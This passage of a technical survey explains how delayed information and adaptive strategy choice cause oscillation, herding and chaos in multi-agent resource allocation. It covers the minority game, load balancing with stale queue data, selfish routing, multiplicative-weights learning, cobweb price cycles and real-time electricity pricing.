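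Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues (2004), in *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments*, extended Hogg and Huberman's model to more agents and resources and proposed an exponential filter, which gives older observations progressively less weight. Each agent then responds to many past states at once, which has an effect similar to that of a population with many delays. They also obtained a stable response by averaging the payoffs for each resource.

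### Bursts of instability

The demonstration with 100 strategies came from solving equations for a very large population. When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents with the same payoffs and strategies, the population also reached its equilibrium but didn't stay there. Long periods of small fluctuations alternated with sudden bursts of large ones, a pattern statisticians call clustered volatility.

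Unlike in the equations, only 80% of agents in the simulation began with a delay of 5, and agents could not leave a strategy that had fewer than five users. Without such a minimum, chance would gradually eliminate strategies for good. With 100 strategies, the minimum reserves up to 500 of the 5,000 agents, which maintains some diversity regardless of selection, but the bursts still occurred.

Bursts of oscillation arise because many different mixes of strategies are stable. At equilibrium, all strategies earn the same reward, so nothing holds the mix at any particular point. Agents keep switching, and chance makes some strategies a little more popular, so the mix follows a random walk. It may eventually enter the region where the equilibrium is unstable, and the resource shares start to oscillate. Strategies then earn different rewards again, selection pushes the mix back into the stable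 region, and the oscillations die out. The population returns to its old equilibrium with a new mix, and the drift begins again.

Youssefmir and Huberman illustrated this with 2,000 agents and three strategies, with delays of 0, 3 and 5. Since the three shares add up to 100%, Youssefmir and Huberman could plot them as a point on a flat map and mark the stable and unstable regions. Over 1,800 time units, the point wandered around the stable region without clear direction, crossed the boundary, and moved back after a burst.

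Bursts were rare but long at a switching rate of γ = 0.01, and more frequent but shorter at γ = 0.2. Faster switching makes the mix of strategies drift faster, but it also makes selection correct the mix sooner. By a rough calculation, if 40% of the 2,000 agents use a strategy, its share typically changes by ten percentage points through chance alone after about 40,000 arrivals and departures. That many take about 200 time units at γ = 0.2 and about 4,000 at γ = 0.01.

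The time needed for a given drift grows only in proportion to the number of agents. It does not grow exponentially, as the time to escape a metastable state does, because an agent loses nothing by changing strategy. Youssefmir and Huberman note that stability therefore increases more slowly with population size than the usual theory of random fluctuations suggests. Adding agents makes bursts rarer but is not an effective way to eliminate them.

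They obtained similar bursts with strategies of another kind. All 5,000 agents now had a delay of 10, but each of 20 strategies added a fixed preference for one resource to the estimated difference in payoffs, ranging from −1, in favour of resource 2, to +1, in favour of resource 1. Their equations settled at the ideal share of 0.75, where both resources have the same payoff, instead of the 0.70 that agents without preferences reach. If one resource has a higher payoff, strategies that favour it do better and gain users until the payoffs are equal.

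This version is stable for a different reason. An agent with a preference of +1 chooses resource 1 more than 99% of the time when the payoffs are equal, so delayed information about small changes hardly affects its choices. Its response slope at equal payoffs is about −0.08, compared with −4.5 for an agent without a preference. A population does not overreact if it has enough agents that strongly prefer each resource. If chance leaves too few of these agents, the equilibrium becomes unstable.

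Real agents may also try strategies at random. If they do so with a small probability β, the mix moves slowly towards an even distribution over all strategies. Youssefmir and Huberman point out that this produces more bursts if the even distribution is unstable. By the same reasoning, random choice should reduce bursts if the even distribution is stable, since it pulls the mix away from the boundary. An even distribution over the delays 0, 3 and 5 is stable in their example, so some random choice would probably have reduced bursts in that population.

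Youssefmir and Huberman speculate that the mechanism might explain clustered volatility in stock returns and exchange rates. They acknowledge that similar bursts in daily exchange rates during high inflation might instead be amplified responses to outside events. Bursts would occur under either explanation, so evidence for theirs would have to show that the mix of trading strategies changed before the burst began.

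### The El Farol bar and the minority game

A separate line of research reached similar conclusions from the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues, 2013) reviews the problem and its many successors. The bar has 60 seats, and 100 people would like to go on Thursdays to hear Irish music, but only if it is not too crowded. They decide without consulting each other and know only the attendance in past weeks.

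Arthur gave each person a few simple rules for predicting attendance, such as an average of recent weeks or a constant like 42. Each person followed the rule that had predicted best so far and replaced rules that did very badly. Average attendance in his model came to 60. Chakraborti and colleagues explain that researchers later traced this result to the balanced set of rules Arthur happened to choose, since other sets do not always produce it. His more general point, that the population needs different expectations to use the bar well, still holds because if all 100 people used the same best rule, they would all make the same choice and always be wrong.

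Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the problem into the minority game. In each round, an odd number N of agents choose between two options, and those who choose the less popular option win. Let A be the difference between the numbers of agents on the two sides. In the version that Chakraborti and colleagues analyse, each winner gains A and each loser loses A, so the whole population loses A² per round. The average of A² measures how wasteful the population is. If every agent chose by tossing a coin, this average would equal N.

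A very simple version of reward-based selection shows the same overshoot as in the first section, with the gap between rounds acting as the delay. All agents share a score U for option 1, which falls when too many of them chose it. The probability that they choose option 1 rises with U, more sharply when the learning rate Γ is higher. In a large population, each round changes the score from U to U − tanh(ΓU). Since tanh(x) is close to x when x is small, each round multiplies a score near zero by about 1 − Γ. With Γ = 1.5, the score moves to −0.5 times its old value, and the swings die out. With Γ = 3, it moves to −2 times its old value, and the swings grow until a large share of the agents changes sides together. The boundary is at Γ = 2. Chakraborti and colleagues report that agents who start with different scores waste less and can learn faster before the population becomes unstable.

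In the original game, agents choose between strategies instead of choosing directly between the options. They all see which option won in each of the last m rounds, which gives 2^m possible histories. A strategy is a table that lists one choice for every history. With a memory of three rounds, there are 8 histories and 256 possible strategies. Each agent receives a few random strategies, usually two, keeps score of how often each would have won, and plays the one with the highest score.

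How well the agents do depends on the ratio of histories to agents. If there are many histories for each agent, the strategies hardly overlap and the population does about as well as if the agents chose at random. As the ratio falls, the agents do better, and the waste is lowest at about 0.4 histories per agent. If the ratio falls much further, there are more agents than distinct strategies. Many agents then hold the same strategies, see the same scores and change sides together, so the average of A² grows in proportion to N² instead of N. This is herding, even though every agent in the minority game is trying to avoid the crowd.

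Noise reduces herding here, as uncertainty does in the PARC model. Agents that are more likely to use the better strategy, but don't always use it, react less strongly to small differences in scores. Reluctance to switch also reduces herding. In one variant that Chakraborti and colleagues describe, winners stay where they are and each loser switches with a small fixed probability. If about one agent switches per round, the population quickly reaches the best possible split.

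An even faster rule adjusts the switching probability to the size of the imbalance. If 600 of 1,001 agents chose one option and 401 the other, each of the 600 should switch with a probability of 16.5%. On average 99 of them do, which leaves 501 and 500. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that agents must know how many others are playing to choose a suitable probability, and that the faster rule also requires the exact imbalance. In an open system, agents would often lack that information or receive it late.

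### Different starting preferences

In the original minority game, all strategies start with a score of zero, so agents with the same two strategies always prefer the same one. In *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, Wong, Lim and Gao instead had each agent distribute R points at random between its two strategies, and measured diversity as R/N, where N is the number of agents. A strategy's score changes by the same amount for everyone who holds it, so the initial differences between agents with the same strategies last throughout the game.

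Their formulas give the size of this effect for 1,023 agents with a memory of one round. With R = 1, the agents' starting preferences are almost the same, and a single round can make a quarter of the population, 256 agents, change sides. The number choosing an option then typically differs from an even split by about 139, compared with about 16 if each agent tossed a coin. With R = 1,023, which is a diversity of 1, only about 13 agents change at a time, and the typical difference falls to about 7.

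The agents still overshoot in each case. With a memory of one round, the winning options follow a repeating four-round pattern, and the two options are never exactly balanced. Diversity reduces the overshoot because agents who hold the same strategies change their minds at different times. When the scores reverse, only agents who were close to indifferent switch. At moderate levels of diversity, the squared deviation is inversely proportional to diversity, so four times as much diversity halves the typical deviation.

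The benefit of diversity has two limits. When diversity is about as large as the number of agents, so few agents switch at each step that chance matters. The population settles into its repeating pattern only when enough agents happen to switch together to reverse the majority, so the patterns that last have unusually large steps. Wong and colleagues call this kinetic sampling, and it makes waste fall more slowly than at lower diversity. Diversity also helps only where agents would otherwise herd. When there are more than about 0.3 histories per agent, different starting scores make no difference, because agents already differ enough in the strategies they hold.

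This form of diversity is more durable than the kind that reward-based selection creates. In Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations, agents switch strategies, so a stabilising mix can drift away while all agents earn the same. Wong and colleagues' agents can't exchange strategies, and each keeps its initial attachment. This prevents bursts caused by such drift, but it also means that their populations can't create diversity if they start without it or replace strategies that no longer suit the resources.

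Nallur, O'Toole and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithm Diversity*, observed that copying made agents' strategies more alike in simulated minority games with 501 agents and 2,000 rounds. In one version, the ten least successful agents regularly replaced their strategies with a combination from two of the ten most successful, with small random changes. When this happened every 20 rounds, most agents won between 700 and 1,000 times. When it happened every 60 rounds or less often, most won fewer times and a few won more. They also report that populations using several learning algorithms distributed winnings more evenly than populations using any single one. Evenness is a different goal from stability, and a population could achieve either without the other.

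### When the reward itself causes herding

Hogg and Huberman reward a strategy with the payoffs that its users obtain. These payoffs measure the benefit to the users, but not the harm to other agents. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) shows how much the two can differ in a version of the bar problem where 168 agents each choose one of seven nights every week. A night is worth most when six people come, and its value falls towards zero as it becomes crowded. There are four times as many agents as the bar can serve well.

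When each night's value was divided equally among the agents who attended, they spread out evenly, with about 24 on each night. This made every night unattractive, and the total value was 3.25 per week. The result was stable because no agent could gain by moving, but its total was the lowest that Wolpert and colleagues obtained. They then rewarded each agent with the difference that its own attendance made to the total. An agent that joins a night with six others slightly lowers that night's value, while one that joins a night with more than a hundred changes almost nothing. Most agents therefore gathered on one night, leaving six on each of the other six, and the total rose to 13.05.

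Rewarding each agent with the total for everyone should also lead to the best result, since nobody can gain at the others' expense. It eventually did, but agents learned slowly because each one's effect was hard to distinguish from those of 167 others. After 2,000 weeks the total was 6.01. Reaching the best result took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the individual reward.

Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, object more directly that market-style rewards can reduce the diversity a group needs. In their model, a yes-or-no outcome depends on many independent factors of different importance. Each agent can watch only one factor and votes according to what it sees, and the majority vote is the group's prediction. Agents copy those who earn more, and the share of agents watching each factor follows the replicator equation, as strategies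 do in Hogg and Huberman's model.

Diversity is essential in this setting because the group must combine many weak signals to do well. With 10,000 factors, even an agent watching the most important one is right only about 50.7% of the time. Mann and Helbing compare three ways of rewarding agents with a fourth case in which agents are spread evenly over all factors.

| Scheme | Who receives a reward | Where agents look | Accuracy with 10,000 factors |
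|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | everyone who was right | almost all at the most important factor | just over 50% |
| Market reward | those who were right share a fixed sum | the most important 10% of factors | about 65% |
| Even spread | nobody | all factors equally | about 80% |
| Minority reward | those who were right when most were wrong | all factors, in proportion to importance | close to 100% |

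The market reward works better than the fixed one because a correct answer is worth more when few others give it. But the incentive is still too weak to keep anyone watching the less important 90% of factors, which together contain much of the information. Mann and Helbing conclude that existing markets may underweight many pieces of information that are useful only in combination.

Their remedy is to reward accurate predictions only when fewer than half of the agents were right. If the group gives too little attention to some factors, its majority vote is wrong on questions where those factors matter, and the agents who attended to them earn rewards. Others copy these agents until the majority stops making the mistake. At the resulting equilibrium, each factor receives attention in proportion to its importance, and the group's predictions are close to perfect.

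In Mann and Helbing's argument, "herding" means only that agents concentrate on the same sources of information. They don't swing back and forth as in the minority game, and information arrives without delay, so Mann and Helbing don't show that market rewards cause oscillations. Their result matters for stability because selection can concentrate a population whenever some strategies always earn more than others. In the PARC example, delays make no difference to earnings once the population is calm, so selection doesn't reduce their variety. If one delay or data source had even a small lasting advantage, agents would gradually switch to it, and the population could lose the mixture that keeps it stable.

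Minority rewards would be difficult to use in practice. They require an outcome that everyone can verify later, so they don't work for questions of taste. They also pay only when the majority was wrong, which becomes rare as the group becomes more accurate, so agents may wait a long time for any income. Mann and Helbing avoid this problem in their simulations by rescaling the rewards to keep the average payment constant. A real scheme would need large prizes for rare events, and agents would have to survive until they won one. Mann and Helbing leave practical implementation to future work.

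Hogg and Huberman's reward formula also omits a delay, because it uses what each strategy earns at the moment of choice, while agents normally learn about success later. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Alboszta and Miękisz (2004), who showed that delays can destabilise a version of the replicator equation. Its own simulations concern agents facing an institution that reacts late to their behaviour. Agents that responded immediately to periods of low alarm took advantage of them and set off oscillations, while agents that learned from their whole history of punishment resisted this. Selection based on a long record is therefore likely to be safer than selection based on the latest results, although it takes longer to correct a mix that has become unstable.

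## Proofs about load balancing, routing and learning

Reward-based selection takes time to find a stabilising mix of strategies, and chance can undo that mix. Computer scientists have mostly asked instead whether the population settles when every agent follows one fixed rule and acts on old information. They have proofs for some rules and measurements from simulated queues for others.

### Comparing two random servers

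*How Useful is Old Information?* (Mitzenmacher, 2000) models a large group of identical servers. Jobs arrive at random moments, and each server receives on average λ jobs in the time it takes to process one, so at λ = 0.9 servers are busy 90% of the time. Jobs read the queue lengths from a bulletin board that may be out of date. If jobs ignore the board and pick servers at random, they spend on average 1/(1 − λ) processing times in the system, or 10 at λ = 0.9.

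With current information, a job does much better if it picks two servers at random and joins the shorter queue. It then has i or more jobs ahead of it only if both servers have at least i jobs. In a very large system, the share of servers with at least i + 1 jobs is therefore λ times the square of the share with at least i. At a load of 0.9, 90% of servers have at least one job, 73% at least two, 48% at least three, 21% at least four and 4% at least five, compared with 59% with at least five if jobs choose at random. Comparing two servers cuts the average time from 10 to about 2.6.

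Outdated load information changes which rule for assigning jobs works best. Suppose there are 100 servers at a load of 0.9, so that about 90 jobs arrive in the time a server takes to process one. A bulletin board, updated once in each such period, shows ten idle servers. If every job goes to the server that looks least loaded, all 90 go to those ten, and each receives about nine jobs and finishes about one. At the next update, other servers have the shortest queues, and new jobs go there instead. Mitzenmacher calls this herd behaviour. In his simulations, sending jobs to the apparently shortest queue was worse than choosing at random even when the board was only slightly out of date, especially at high loads.

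Comparing two random servers limits the size of the crowd, because a job can go only to one of the two servers it picked. No server can receive jobs at more than twice the average rate, and in the same situation each idle server receives about 1.7 jobs per processing time instead of nine. If jobs compare three servers, the limit is three times the average rate, and each idle server receives about 2.4 jobs per processing time. This helps to explain why comparing two servers beat comparing three over a wide range of update intervals, a result that surprised Mitzenmacher.

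In simulations where every job saw the queues exactly as they were 1, 5 or 10 processing times earlier, comparing two servers gave average times of 3.23, 4.94 and 6.74 respectively, all well below 10. But random choice becomes the best rule if the information is old enough.

Much of this evidence is numerical. Mitzenmacher described an infinitely large system with differential equations and compared their predictions with simulations of 100 servers. At a load of 0.9, the two differed by 1–2% when each job was sent to the shortest of two or three queues, and by 8–17% when it was sent to the shortest queue of all. With periodic updates, the equations always settled into a repeating cycle, but he could not prove that they must. When the age of the information varies randomly, he proved that a system starting close to its equilibrium stays close.

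Every rule also did much better when the age of each job's information varied randomly around an average of T than when the age was always T. Ages spread evenly from 0 to 2T worked much better than ages spread from T/2 to 3T/2. As with the mixtures of delays in the PARC model, when the ages vary, jobs no longer react together and some have almost current information.

A dispatcher that can see the whole board can do better still. One of Mitzenmacher's rules uses the known arrival rate to estimate when the short queues have filled up. If the board shows 10% of servers idle at a load of 0.9, the idle servers receive one job each, on average, within a ninth of a processing time. After that, jobs choose at random among all servers that the board shows with at most one job, and so on. Under another rule, each new job adds itself to the board, but the board does not record departures until the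 next update. Both rules did better than comparing two servers when updates were rare, and the second did better than the first. But the first needs an accurate arrival rate, and the second needs a single board that all jobs can change. *An approximate analysis of load balancing using stale state information* concludes that sending each customer to the queue with the shortest expected length can also harm performance.

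### Jobs that ignore the rule

Comparing two servers works if every job does it, but a selfish job might read the whole board and take the shortest queue. Mitzenmacher simulated this with 100 servers at a load of 0.9, and the table gives the average time jobs spent in the system.

| Age of information | If all jobs compare two servers | Share of selfish jobs | Selfish jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
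| 1 | 3.23 | 1% | 2.20 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 3.23 | 25% | 3.03 | 3.26 |
| 5 | 4.94 | 1% | 4.67 | 4.96 |
| 5 | 4.94 | 25% | 7.16 | 5.71 |
| 10 | 6.74 | 1% | 6.89 | 6.81 |
| 10 | 6.74 | 25% | 10.94 | 8.24 |

When information is fresh, selfish jobs gain an advantage and do little harm. When 10% of jobs were selfish and the information was one processing time old, the average time over all jobs fell slightly, to 3.14. With information five processing times old, the advantage disappears once about 5% of jobs are selfish, because they crowd into the same queues. With information ten processing times old, even 1% of selfish jobs do worse than the rest. Selfish behaviour therefore limits itself if jobs aim to reduce their average time and can compare it with that of others.

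For jobs with deadlines, avoiding a very long wait may matter more than a low average time. With information ten processing times old and 5% of jobs selfish, the selfish jobs took longer on average (7.51 against 6.98), but their times varied less. Selfish behavior may therefore suit jobs with deadlines even when it makes them slower on average.

### Switching routes with limited probability

In a network, agents choose among paths whose links slow down as traffic grows. Fischer and Vöcking (2005), in *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, studied a model with infinitely many agents, each controlling a negligible amount of traffic. A board lists the latency of every link, the time traffic takes to cross it, and is updated only once in every period T. At random moments, each agent samples another path, compares the posted latencies and decides whether to switch. The population is at a Wardrop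 equilibrium when no agent could get a faster journey by switching.

Fischer and Vöcking showed that agents who always switch to the better path cause oscillation, however often the board changes. For example, suppose there are two routes, and each takes 10 minutes multiplied by its share of the traffic. Let T be the time between board updates, measured in units of the average interval between one agent's reviews. As long as the board shows route 1 as slower, everyone who reviews there leaves, so its share is multiplied by e^(−T) before the next update. The traffic settles into a cycle in which the larger share at each update is 1/(1 + e^(−T)). With T = 1, the shares swing between 73% and 27%. With T = 0.1, they swing between 52.5% and 47.5%. More frequent updates shrink the swing but never remove it, as in the two-server model at the start.

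Oscillation can disappear if agents switch only with a probability that depends on the advantage. Suppose this probability is a (per minute) times the posted difference in minutes, and let b be the slope of the latency, here 10 minutes. If route 1 has a share of ½ + d, where d is small, the posted difference is 2bd. During one period, a fraction 2abdT of the agents on route 1, who make up about half the traffic, switch to route 2, so the next imbalance is about (1 − abT) times the old one. The imbalance dies out if abT is less than 2, and it does so without alternating between routes if abT is less than 1.

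For T = 2, the limit on a is 0.1, so an agent who sees an advantage of one minute should switch with a probability below 10%. With a = 0.05, a share of 60% falls to 49% at the next update and then returns to 50%. With a = 0.25, the share goes from 60% to 22%, then to 89%, and eventually oscillates between about 12% and 88%.

*Dynamic Selfish Routing* (Fischer, 2007) gives a condition of the same form for general networks. Agents must switch at a rate inversely proportional to the steepest slope of the latency functions and to the length of the update period. Under this condition, a large class of rules converges to equilibrium for any finite period if the slopes are bounded.

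The condition guarantees convergence because it makes a quantity called the potential fall over time. The potential is the sum, over all links, of the area under each link's latency curve up to its current traffic. When an agent moves to a faster path, the potential falls in proportion to the time the agent saves. With current information, every switch lowers the potential until no agent can gain by switching. With old information, some agents move to paths that have meanwhile become slower, which raises the potential. If agents switch slowly enough, latencies change only a little during each period, so most moves still lead to faster paths and the potential falls from one update to the next. In the two-route example, the potential is b(¼ + d²), so it falls whenever the imbalance shrinks.

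A condition based on the steepest slope can force agents to adjust very slowly, because links near their capacity have steep latency curves. Fischer showed that agents can avoid much of this slowdown by choosing carefully which paths to sample. The time they need to get close to equilibrium then depends mainly on elasticity, the percentage change in latency for a 1% change in traffic, and only logarithmically on the slope. Fischer also built a traffic-management protocol on these ideas. In simulations with realistic web traffic, it settled quickly and increased throughput.

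Real networks carry a limited number of data flows, each too large to neglect. For this case, *Distributed Adaptive Routing in Communication Networks* (Jonglez and Gaujal, 2016) presents an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to a state in which no flow can reduce its delay by changing its path. The algorithm uses only local information and tolerates outdated information, measurement errors and unsynchronized clocks.

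Agents may not want to follow a cautious rule. In the two-route example with abT below 1, the route that the board shows as faster remains faster until the next update. An agent who always switched to it would do better than one who switched with a small probability, but if everyone always switched, the oscillation would return. *Information Lags Induce Cycles in Congestion Games* examines agents who choose how sensitively to respond, and finds that their interest in avoiding oscillation conflicts with their other incentives. Whether a mixed population falls into cycles depends on its average sensitivity and on the information lag, so a few impatient agents don't cause cycles if the others are cautious enough.

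### Chaos from learning rules

Agents can also learn from the costs they have experienced. Under the multiplicative weights rule, an agent keeps a weight for each option and chooses options with probability proportional to their weights. After every round, it multiplies each weight by (1 − ε)^cost, so options with higher costs lose weight faster. The step size ε (epsilon) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly one round affects the next. The factor can also be written as e^(−η·cost), where η (eta) is close to ε when ε is small.

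Suppose a large population uses this rule with η = 0.1 on two routes. Route 1 costs 3 for each unit of traffic on it and route 2 costs 1, so the costs are equal when a quarter of the traffic uses route 1. Total traffic is 40 units, and 30% of it starts on route 1. Route 1 then costs 36 and route 2 costs 28. The rule multiplies the odds of choosing route 1 by e^(−0.8), or 0.45, and its share falls to 16%. In the following rounds the share is 44%, 4%, 53%, 1%, 36%, 9%, 56%, 1%, 29%, 18% and 41%, with no visible pattern.

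The reason is again the strength of the response. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies a small imbalance by 1 − 0.075D, where D is the total traffic. This factor is −0.5 with 20 units, so the swings die out, and −2 with 40 units, so small swings grow. The system becomes unstable above about 27 units. Halving η at 40 units would restore stability.

At 50 units, a theorem by Li and Yorke (1975) proves that chaos exists. It applies when some starting value rises twice and then falls back to or below where it began. Here, a share of 0.1% on route 1 rises to 12.7%, then to 63.0%, and then drops to 0.09%. The theorem guarantees regular cycles of every length and infinitely many starting points with irregular paths, but a typical starting point may still end up in a regular cycle.

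*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proves that one form of this update rule can produce cycles and chaos even with two agents and two options. A nearly identical form, which multiplies each weight by 1 − ε·cost, always converges in congestion games. Its weights stay positive only if ε·cost is below 1, which limits the step size when costs are large. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2020) shows that rising demand alone can destabilise traffic on two routes with linear costs. With enough demand, the traffic ends up alternating between two states if the equilibrium is an even split, and becomes chaotic otherwise.

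They also proved that the average share on each route over time still equals its equilibrium share. Each round changes the logarithm of the odds in proportion to the share's deviation from equilibrium, so if the odds stay within limits, the deviations must average out to zero. In the example with 40 units, the average share on route 1 over the first 12 rounds is 24.7%, very close to the equilibrium share of 25%. But the swings raise the average cost per agent from 30 at equilibrium to about 35.7, an increase of 19%.

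This kind of chaos comes from agents reacting too strongly to the costs of the last round, which they all know exactly. It does not require old information. The gap between rounds acts as a short delay, as in the minority game, but it does not cause instability if the step size is small enough.

Smaller learning steps allow longer delays before oscillation begins. In the learning model of *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information*, halving the step size from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the delay at which lasting oscillations began from 106 to 218 time steps. In another game, halving the weight that the agents gave to rewards raised it from 33 to 145. These thresholds come from numerical solutions of the model's equation, and a simplified formula predicted them to within about 7% in both games when the delays were long. The settings that prevented oscillation were the opposite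 of those that bring agents close to the best outcome when information is current.

### False information and rejection by servers

All these remedies require the agents to follow a suitable rule. Metzler and colleagues assume that the clients are selfish and that nobody can change how they decide, so the servers have to prevent the oscillation. In their two-server model, each client receives the wrong answer with probability p, so a fraction 1 − p of clients joins the queue that looked shorter and a fraction p joins the other one. The gap between the queues then changes at a rate of 2(1 − 2p) instead of 2. This multiplies the size of the swing by 1 − 2p and leaves its period unchanged. With a delay of 5 processing times and p = 0.25, the swing falls from 10 clients to 5.

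The random answers also add noise. Over one delay, chance typically shifts the gap by 2√(2p(1 − p)τ), which is about 3 clients for τ = 5 and p = 0.4. The regular swing shrinks to 2 clients in that case, so it is smaller than the noise. For a delay of 500, the same p reduces the swing from 1,000 clients to 200, and the noise is only about 31 clients. False information is therefore most useful when the oscillations are large.

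It also makes the system slower to adapt. Suppose a fraction b of clients always uses server 1. Even when server 1 is clearly overloaded, it receives these clients and a fraction p of the others. Its share, b + (1 − b)p, must stay below one half, or its queue will keep growing. So p must be below (1 − 2b)/(2 − 2b), which is 0.375 when 20% of clients are loyal to server 1. A similar limit applies when the servers differ in speed. If one is twice as fast as the other, two thirds of clients should use it, so p must be below one third.

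Servers that don't control the public information can turn clients away instead. If each server rejects a request with probability r and the client tries the other one after each rejection, a fraction r/(1 + r) of requests ends up at the server the client didn't choose first. This has the same effect as false information with p equal to that fraction. Rejecting a third of requests corresponds to p = 0.25. A strong effect requires many attempts, since p = 0.4 takes a rejection rate of two thirds and an average of three attempts per request.

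Metzler and colleagues obtained better results when each server rejected requests in proportion to the length of its own queue. Suppose that 75 clients are at server 1 and 25 at server 2, that the rejection rate is 1% per client in the queue, and that rejected clients switch servers until one accepts them. Server 1 then rejects 75% of requests and server 2 rejects 25%. Of the clients whose old information sends them to server 1, 69% end up at server 2. Of those who try server 2 first, 92% end up there. Each server has access to its current queue length, so the rejections correct choices that clients made from outdated information.

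This method damps both the oscillations and the noise, and it improves throughput when queues would otherwise run empty. When the swings are small compared with the number of clients, the two rejection rates are almost equal, and the method affects the oscillations in the same way as a constant rate. The servers need to know roughly how many clients there are, because if the rejection rate rises by more than 2/N per client in the queue, where N is the total number of clients, both servers can refuse every request before either queue holds half the clients.

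### Matching the response to the age of the information

In each of these models, stability depends on how much the agents do before they see the effect of their earlier actions. Comparing two servers caps the number of jobs that can arrive between updates. Smooth routing reduces the probability of switching as the update period grows, and a smaller step size has the same effect in learning. False information multiplies the clients' net response by 1 − 2p. In general, agents should respond less strongly when their information is older.

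This principle is hard to apply because the right strength also depends on how steeply costs rise and on total demand, and a single agent in an open system knows neither with certainty. In the routing example, a step size that is safe with 20 units of traffic produces erratic swings with 40, although no agent has changed its behaviour. A very weak response avoids this problem, but the agents then take longer to react when a server fails or a route closes.

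## Models of price instability

An agent that matches its response to the age of its information also needs to know how crowded the resources are. In a market, the price summarises this in one number. It rises when buyers want more than sellers offer and falls when they want less, so a buyer can respond to total demand without knowing who the other buyers are. But buyers and sellers who act on an old price are responding to a shortage or surplus that may already have disappeared, as the clients in the two-server model do when they act on old queue lengths.

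### The cobweb model

The oldest model of this kind concerns goods that take time to produce. Farmers decide how much to plant based on the last price, but sell at the price after the harvest. Ezekiel (1938), in *The Cobweb Theorem*, traced the idea to 1930, when Umberto Ricci in Italy, Jan Tinbergen in the Netherlands and Henry Schultz in the United States worked it out, apparently independently. The path of prices on a supply and demand diagram looks like a cobweb around the point where the curves cross.

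Suppose buyers in each of two markets take 200 − 10p tonnes at price p. In market A, producers bring 50 + 5q tonnes, where q is last season's price. In market B, they respond more strongly to that price and bring −50 + 15q tonnes. Both markets balance at a price of 10 and an output of 100 tonnes. Bad weather then cuts one harvest to 80 tonnes.

| Season | Output in A | Price in A | Output in B | Price in B |
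|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 12 | 80 | 12 |
| 2 | 110 | 9 | 130 | 7 |
| 3 | 95 | 10.5 | 55 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 102.5 | 9.75 | 167.5 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 98.75 | 10.13 | 0 | 20 |

Each season multiplies the price's difference from 10 by −0.5 in market A and by −1.5 in market B. The size of this factor is the slope of supply divided by the slope of demand. If the slopes were equal in size, the price would alternate between 12 and 8 forever, Ezekiel's case of continuous fluctuation. *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting* gives the classical condition for stability, that demand must be more elastic than supply, where elasticity is the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price.

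In the cobweb model, the ratio of the supply and demand slopes affects stability as the response slope does in the PARC equation, but there is no critical delay. All producers choose their output at the same time, so a longer lag only slows the cycle. If a crop takes two seasons to grow, odd and even seasons form two separate cobwebs with the same stability threshold.

Market B's swings can't grow forever, because planting can't fall below zero. Producers would probably change their behaviour before it reached zero. Compared with selling at the balanced price of 10, they gain 4.5 per tonne on 55 tonnes in season 3, about 250 in total, and lose 6.75 per tonne on 167.5 tonnes in season 4, about 1,130 in total. According to *The Quiddity of the Cobweb Theorem* (1967), such accumulated losses must eventually affect how producers respond, so real markets should converge more readily than the simple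 theory predicts.

*Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* describes how later versions of the theory replaced this naive rule with adaptive and then rational expectations. Adaptive producers correct their forecast by only part of the last error. If the producers in market B corrected theirs by half the error, the price after the bad harvest would go from 12 to 8.5 to 10.4, and the swings would die out. The swings would still grow if the correction exceeded 80%. Using a smaller step size in learning is the same remedy. Producers with rational expectations know how the market works and forecast correctly on average, so the cycle disappears and only the effects of unpredictable events remain.

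### Electricity prices that follow demand

*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) found that proposals to charge consumers the current wholesale price of electricity could produce a similar cycle. Supporters expect consumers to use less when power is expensive, which would reduce peaks in demand.

The grid operator sets a price for each short interval, typically five minutes. It knows what generators charge but not how consumers will react, so it has to forecast demand. In the simplest version, it assumes demand will be the same as in the last interval and sets the price at the cost of producing the last unit needed. If the price is too high, consumers cut back. The operator then expects low demand and sets a low price, and consumers switch their appliances on again.

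Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the price settles if demand is less elastic than supply at every price. In the cobweb model, supply must instead be less elastic than demand. The condition is reversed because producers' reactions reach the market one period late in the cobweb model, while on the grid consumers' reactions affect the price one interval late.

Suppose the price is 20% too high and the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity is always 0.5. The price is next 9% too low and then 5% too high. With a ratio of 1.5, it is next 24% too low and then 51% too high.

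The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. In one of their examples, part of demand is fixed, and the price in each interval is 2u + 1/(2λ²), where u is the fixed demand and λ is the last price. With u = 0.3, the elasticity ratio approaches 2 at very low prices, which violates the condition. Yet the price settles near 1.05, where each interval multiplies a small deviation by about −0.86. With no fixed demand, the ratio is 2 at every price and the price swings grow. Roozbehani and colleagues generalised the definition of elasticity to prove stability in cases like u = 0.3.

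A stable market can still be volatile because factors other than price, such as the weather, also change demand. If θ is the highest elasticity ratio at any price, the average change in supply from one interval to the next is at most C/(1 − θ), where C depends on the size of these outside disturbances. This limit is 2C at θ = 0.5 and 10C at θ = 0.9, but the average change in a particular market may be much smaller.

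In their simulations, volatility depended heavily on how much of the demand responded to price. In a 24-hour simulation with an average demand of about 4 gigawatts, prices were 51 times as volatile as without real-time pricing when about 7.5% of demand was fixed. In a second market, with different costs and about 70% of demand fixed, demand was 2.3 times as volatile. They conclude that real-time pricing for a small part of the population would not severely destabilise the grid, but that batteries and automatic appliances, which make demand more elastic, could.

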